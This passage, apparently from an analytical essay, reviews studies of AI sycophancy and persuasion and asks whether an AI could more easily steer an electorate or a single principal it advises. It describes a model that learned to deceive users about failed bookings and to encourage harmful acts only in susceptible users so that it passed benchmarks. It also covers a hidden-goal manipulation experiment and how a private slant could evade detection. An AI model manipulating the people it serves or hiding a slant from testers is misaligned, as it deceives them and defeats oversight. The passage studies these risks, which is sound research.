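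The single-elite result also depends on opinion staying the same between periods, but most of the effect in the chatbot experiments faded within months. An elite that paid to bring support closer to 50% would have to keep paying to hold it there. A daily news channel or a widely used assistant could keep support near 50% more easily than a campaign could.

Nobody has measured Kunievsky's cost curve, and the shifts in the example are far larger than any campaign has produced late in a general election. The model is also deliberately vague about what makes persuasion expensive. Language models have made messages cheaper to write, but campaigns still have to buy voters' attention. Attention accounted for nearly all the cost of the chatbot conversations that Chen and colleagues bought through Meta ads. The model's falling costs better describe someone who already has an audience, such as a government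 with its own media or a company whose assistant millions of people use.

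## An electorate compared with a single principal

The formal models assume that a message has some effect on each voter and calculate the resulting vote count. Comparing an electorate with a single principal also requires knowing how much an AI system can influence one person it works with. Most of the evidence on this influence comes from ordinary chatbot users. No published experiment appears to have tried to steer a chief executive or a head of government, so conclusions about principals are partly inferred from people with less power and fewer advisers.

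### Singling out susceptible users

Developers often train assistants on people's ratings of their answers, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what a model learns when some of those ratings reward bad behavior. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on ratings from language models that simulated users. In one setting, users described a temptation such as drug use and liked replies that encouraged them to give in. In another, the assistant's booking tool failed without users seeing it, and they disliked hearing about the failure.

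Within a few rounds of training, the assistant was encouraging drug use and claiming that failed bookings had gone through. The researchers then repeated the first setting with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognize those users from signs of their character and encouraged only them, while giving the other 98% sensible advice.

Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect this, because the new model scored about the same as the original. Removing harmful conversations from the training data had mixed results. The booking assistant stopped lying but began talking users out of booking at all.

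The users were simulated and the model was small even for 2024, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will score its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on the average rater, but users reveal a great deal in conversation, so it can learn tricks that work on a particular user. Voters casting secret ballots resemble the anonymous raters, and a single principal resembles the known user. This analogy is an inference, since the experiment did not involve elections.

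### Assistants that agree too readily

Commercial assistants have a milder version of the problem called *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. The models also took the writer's side in 51% of the Reddit posts they were given in which the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

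In one experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who got a version that did not flatter them, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. The team later published the work in *Science* (2026) with a third experiment, which brought the total to 2,405 participants.

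Records of real use show a similar preference. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs about reality, but users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favorably than average. In some of the worst cases, people treated the assistant as an authority and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

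*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against a large effect. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people a series of decisions from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to give away and which policies to support. Each person first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI offered 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the opposite.

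They attribute this to the AI also supplying facts and considerations people had missed, which outweighed the flattery. Accuracy improved slightly on tasks with a correct answer. But in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a popular chatbot's ordinary replies raised people's confidence without bringing them closer to the truth.

The studies also make different comparisons. Cheng's team compared a flattering AI with one that did not flatter, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an AI with no AI. A flattering assistant can therefore be worse than one that doesn't flatter and still be better than no assistant. In a quarrel, the assistant also hears only one side, which may make its agreement more harmful.

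Agreeing with someone does not steer them in the sense used here, because it moves them in the direction they were already going. Flattery probably helps a persuader mainly by building trust, which could make later advice more effective. None of these studies tests whether it does.

### An AI with a hidden goal

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports nine experiments that directly tested deliberate influence on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one option. The researchers gave one version of the model the goal without suggesting tactics, and forbade it to deceive. They told the other version to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals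 to fear, guilt and false urgency. A comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to the model.

The table gives the share of people who initially opposed the persuader's side and crossed over to it, calculated from the study's results.

| Subject | One-sided cards | AI with a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
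| Health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, 30.3% of the manipulative version's replies contained at least one of the tactics, compared with 8.8% of the other version's. But the two versions were about equally persuasive, and people who heard appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their minds. A principal who watches only for obvious manipulation could therefore miss most of the influence.

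People do not always act on what they come to believe. About 15% of those who talked to either AI about a policy agreed to donate to a related cause, compared with 12% of those who read cards. The difference was not statistically significant. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their study of one-to-one conversations only partly addresses the manipulation of groups.

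### Weeks of conversation

A principal's assistant would talk to the same person for months or years, but the available experiments lasted a month or less. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans spent three weeks either discussing personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or using none. People generally still preferred advice from friends and family, but the margin was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale for those with the sycophantic AI than for those with the neutral one.

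Users of the sycophantic AI also felt increasingly understood, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. They were no more certain of their views than the neutral group, so repeated flattery mainly affected whom they wanted to consult. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to a sycophantic AI felt less need to discuss the problem further with the person they would normally have asked. This could weaken the protection that human advisers give a principal, although the effects were small and the conversations were about personal matters.

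People may also become more willing to accept what an AI tells them. In a month-long study of conversations about fake news, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), users' rate of agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% to 28.5%. Some of that increase may be reasonable if the AI was usually right. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that, in conversations between people and chatbots, the chatbot's influence on the person was detectable for about twice as many steps as the person's influence on the chatbot.

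Better evidence on repeated persuasion may come from *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of persuasive conversations with 770 Italian adults. It measured persuasion after each of four sessions per person. So far, the longer studies show growing trust and agreement, but they do not show that months of deliberate persuasion can change an important decision.

### Why an electorate might be harder to steer

Most of this case comes from campaign research, although the researchers were mainly writing about campaigns. Chen and colleagues emphasize how hard it is to get people to talk to a persuader. Kalla and Broockman argue that party labels settle most votes in a general election before a campaign contacts voters. Spenkuch and Toniatti found that most of the votes moved by presidential ads in 2008 canceled out because both sides were advertising.

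An effort to reach millions of people is also hard to hide, which gives opponents and journalists time to respond. David Rand pointed out that the secret ballot keeps a persuader from finding out which messages changed votes.

These obstacles matter less to a company whose assistant people already use. It does not need to buy attention, and it may face no organized opponent if nobody knows that its answers favor one side. Party loyalty and the secret ballot would still limit its influence.

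### Why an electorate might be easier to steer

Near a tie, a push too small for any one voter to notice can decide the result. Mossel and colleagues proved a version of this for independent voters. In the example of 10,001 voters, the same nudge had a far larger effect on the group's decision than on one person's, even with common shocks.

Individual voters also have little reason to check what they hear. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that it is rational for most voters to stay poorly informed, because one vote almost never changes the outcome. A voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate may reasonably decide not to spend an hour checking the answer, while a chief executive about to sign a large contract would probably check.

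Millions of people might also get their advice from one source. If that source were slanted, it would push many of the 8% of American adults who consult chatbots about elections in the same direction. In Heese and Lauermann's model, which makes strong assumptions, a single sender can mislead a large electorate with linked private messages that would not mislead a voter deciding alone. Today's users are divided among several assistants whose slants may differ, so the danger would be greater if one company dominated.

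### Why a single principal might be easier or harder

An AI assistant can study one principal closely. It sees the principal's questions, worries and past decisions, and similar information let the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment single out susceptible users. It also has regular access without paying for attention, and it can raise a subject minutes before a decision, so the effect has no time to fade. Senior people already use these systems. Sharma and colleagues cite evidence that members of the British House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches.

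A single principal, however, can hire advisers, order an independent check and stop using the system. They also know that their decision counts. In Alonso and Câmara's model, a persuader can leave a majority of voters worse off, but cannot do this to a lone decision-maker who reasons correctly and knows how the persuader selected the evidence.

Warnings might help a principal come closer to those conditions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning before people talked to a persuasive chatbot, and one of its studies added information about that chatbot's motives. But Carrella and colleagues found that a pop-up warning did not remove the advantage of microtargeted ads.

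Suspicion gives a person only limited protection. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a perfectly rational user who suspects that a chatbot may be flattering them. The user quickly sees through heavy flattery, but is still generally more likely to become convinced of something false than a user whose chatbot makes errors without flattering.

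A principal therefore has better defenses than a voter, but they work only if the principal uses them. The experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues give some reason to worry that principals won't, because people trusted the flattering AI more and felt less need to talk to anyone else.

### How many voters a persuader must reach

Suppose a conversation raises the chance that a voter or a principal chooses the persuader's option by the same small amount, the effect lasts until the decision, and nobody argues back. The chance that an evenly torn principal chooses the persuader's option then rises by this amount. For an electorate, the gain in the option's chance of winning depends on the expected margin, the forecast error σ and the share of voters reached, as in the earlier formula for close races.

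The table, calculated from that formula, shows the share of voters a persuader would have to reach before the electorate became easier to steer than the principal.

| Expected margin | σ is 3 points | σ is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 4% | 6% |
| 3 points | 6% | 8% |
| 6 points | 28% | 13% |
| 14 points | impossible | impossible |

In a toss-up, an assistant that influences 8% of voters would have more power over the result than over one undecided person's choice. In a race with an expected margin of 14 points, it would not, even if it reached every voter. An AI trying to influence many elections would therefore get most of its power from the few close ones.

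But the effects are unlikely to be equal. In the American trials by Lin and colleagues, conversations moved opinions on an obscure ballot question by more than 10 points, but their lasting effect on stated presidential votes was probably about half a point. If a principal facing an unfamiliar choice moved by 10 points and voters by half a point, the share of voters needed would be 20 times as high as if the effects were equal. In a toss-up, that is about 75% of the electorate with σ at 3 points, and over 100% with σ at 5 points.

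The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that opinion shifts are also only a rough guide to what a principal will do. Still, one principal with no firm view is probably easier to steer than the electorate in a prominent general election, unless the race is very close and the persuader can reach most voters.

### Feedback, detection and reversal

The persuader learns about a principal much faster than about an electorate. It sees the principal's reactions immediately and usually finds out what they decided, while votes can be verified only as totals on election day. But one person makes few decisions, and the persuader cannot know what they would have decided without persuasion. An AI that tried to persuade a principal on a random half of yes-or-no decisions would need about 780 decisions in total to reliably detect a 10-point effect. In an electorate, detecting a 1-point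 effect takes about 78,000 people but only one election, if those people answer a survey.

Outsiders can detect a slant more easily when it affects everyone than when it affects one principal. Anybody can ask a public assistant the same question from several accounts, as the Princeton researchers did. A principal's conversations are private, and a system that slanted only those conversations could pass ordinary tests, as the model that targeted 2% of users did.

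Manipulation is also harder to keep secret when it targets many people. If each manipulative conversation had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making someone notice and complain, conversations with 100,000 voters would almost certainly lead to at least one complaint. If the AI talked to one principal every day for four years, the chance would be about 14%. However, a voter's complaint might be ignored, whereas a principal who noticed could act immediately.

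A principal can also reverse a decision the next day, unless it started a war or gave up something that cannot be recovered. Voters usually have to wait for the next election. The persuasion may wear off sooner, as most of it did within about ten months in the British trials, but the result of the vote stays in force. One advantage of elections is that the losing side has a strong motive to investigate and try again. A principal who has come to trust the AI more than their advisers may have nobody close by with both the motive and the power to object.

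No study has tested the same AI's influence on both an electorate and a single principal, so these comparisons are inferences from separate kinds of evidence. They suggest that a principal is more exposed to slow, private influence, while an electorate is more exposed to a small, well-timed push on many voters in the same direction.

### Votes on what an AI should value

General elections may be a poor guide to votes on how an AI system should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public involvement in technology, held one such vote, which Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI*. According to *C3AI* (2025), the organizers collected public input on AI behavior through a voting system and chose guidelines based on the votes each received. They grouped these guidelines and rewrote them by hand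 as principles, then trained and evaluated a model on them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, calls this a kind of majority rule by the participants.

In such a process, the proposed principles have no party labels, most participants probably know little about the choices, and no opposing campaign is trying to win them over. Obscure ballot measures share these conditions, and Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of 3.23 points in them, compared with almost none late in a general election. Evidence from presidential races therefore probably understates how easily a persuader could move such a vote.

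The number of participants may matter even more. Suppose 1,000 people vote on a principle and 48% support it. It would pass if 21 opponents switched. A persuader would have to reach about 650 people at the average ballot-measure effect, but only about 210 with a 10-point effect like that of the chatbots in Massachusetts. Those 210 conversations would cost about $500 at the $2.39 each that Chen and colleagues calculated for Prolific. An outsider would first have to identify the participants, but an assistant they already used would not.

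A principle with 20% support would need 301 switches, far more than either effect would produce. Many proposed principles, such as a rule against lying, probably have lopsided support, so a persuader would do best to focus on the contested ones.

Voters and a principal would also face the same unfamiliar question, which makes the assumption of equal effects more plausible than in a presidential race. Votes like this are hard to forecast, so σ might be 10 points, as in the earlier guess for ballot measures. In an even contest, the electorate would then be easier to steer than one undecided principal if the persuader reached more than about 13% of voters.

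When a vote is about AI, the experience of using a chatbot could itself change voters' views, even if they talk to it about something else. A presidential candidate can't have such conversations with every voter. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares how people's views change after talking to AI models with how they changed in earlier deliberative polls, in which people discuss an issue before giving their opinions. Six of its 12 topics concern how chatbots should interact with people. To account for the effect of using a chatbot, its comparison group also talked to one, but about travel.

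One of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments resembles a small vote of this kind. After short conversations with three unlabeled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, 54.6% of 500 participants chose to continue with the sycophantic one, though no campaign had told them to prefer flattery. Those who chose it tended to say it had understood them best. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants found a more sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one, so people would not always choose flattery. They seem to like some agreement in personal conversations but less of it when they need to make a good decision.

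Other people also shaped the 2023 outcome after the participants did. Huang and colleagues report that four people turned the public's input into principles. A persuader could have tried to influence those four, for example by suggesting how to merge or phrase statements, without changing any participant's vote. An AI system that helped with the rewriting would have been well placed to do this. There is no evidence that anyone tried.

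A steered result would also be easier to correct, because organizers could repeat a small vote with new participants and see whether the result held, which nobody can do with a presidential election. A repeat vote would expose an attempt to influence particular participants but not a slant in an assistant that the whole population uses. Training also loosens the connection between the vote and the AI's behavior, and *C3AI* notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model follows each principle in its constitution.

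For now, evidence from low-profile ballot measures is a better guide to a vote on how AI systems should behave than evidence from general elections. If parties took clear positions on the question, as Trump's order on "woke" AI suggests they might, the vote would come to resemble a general election.
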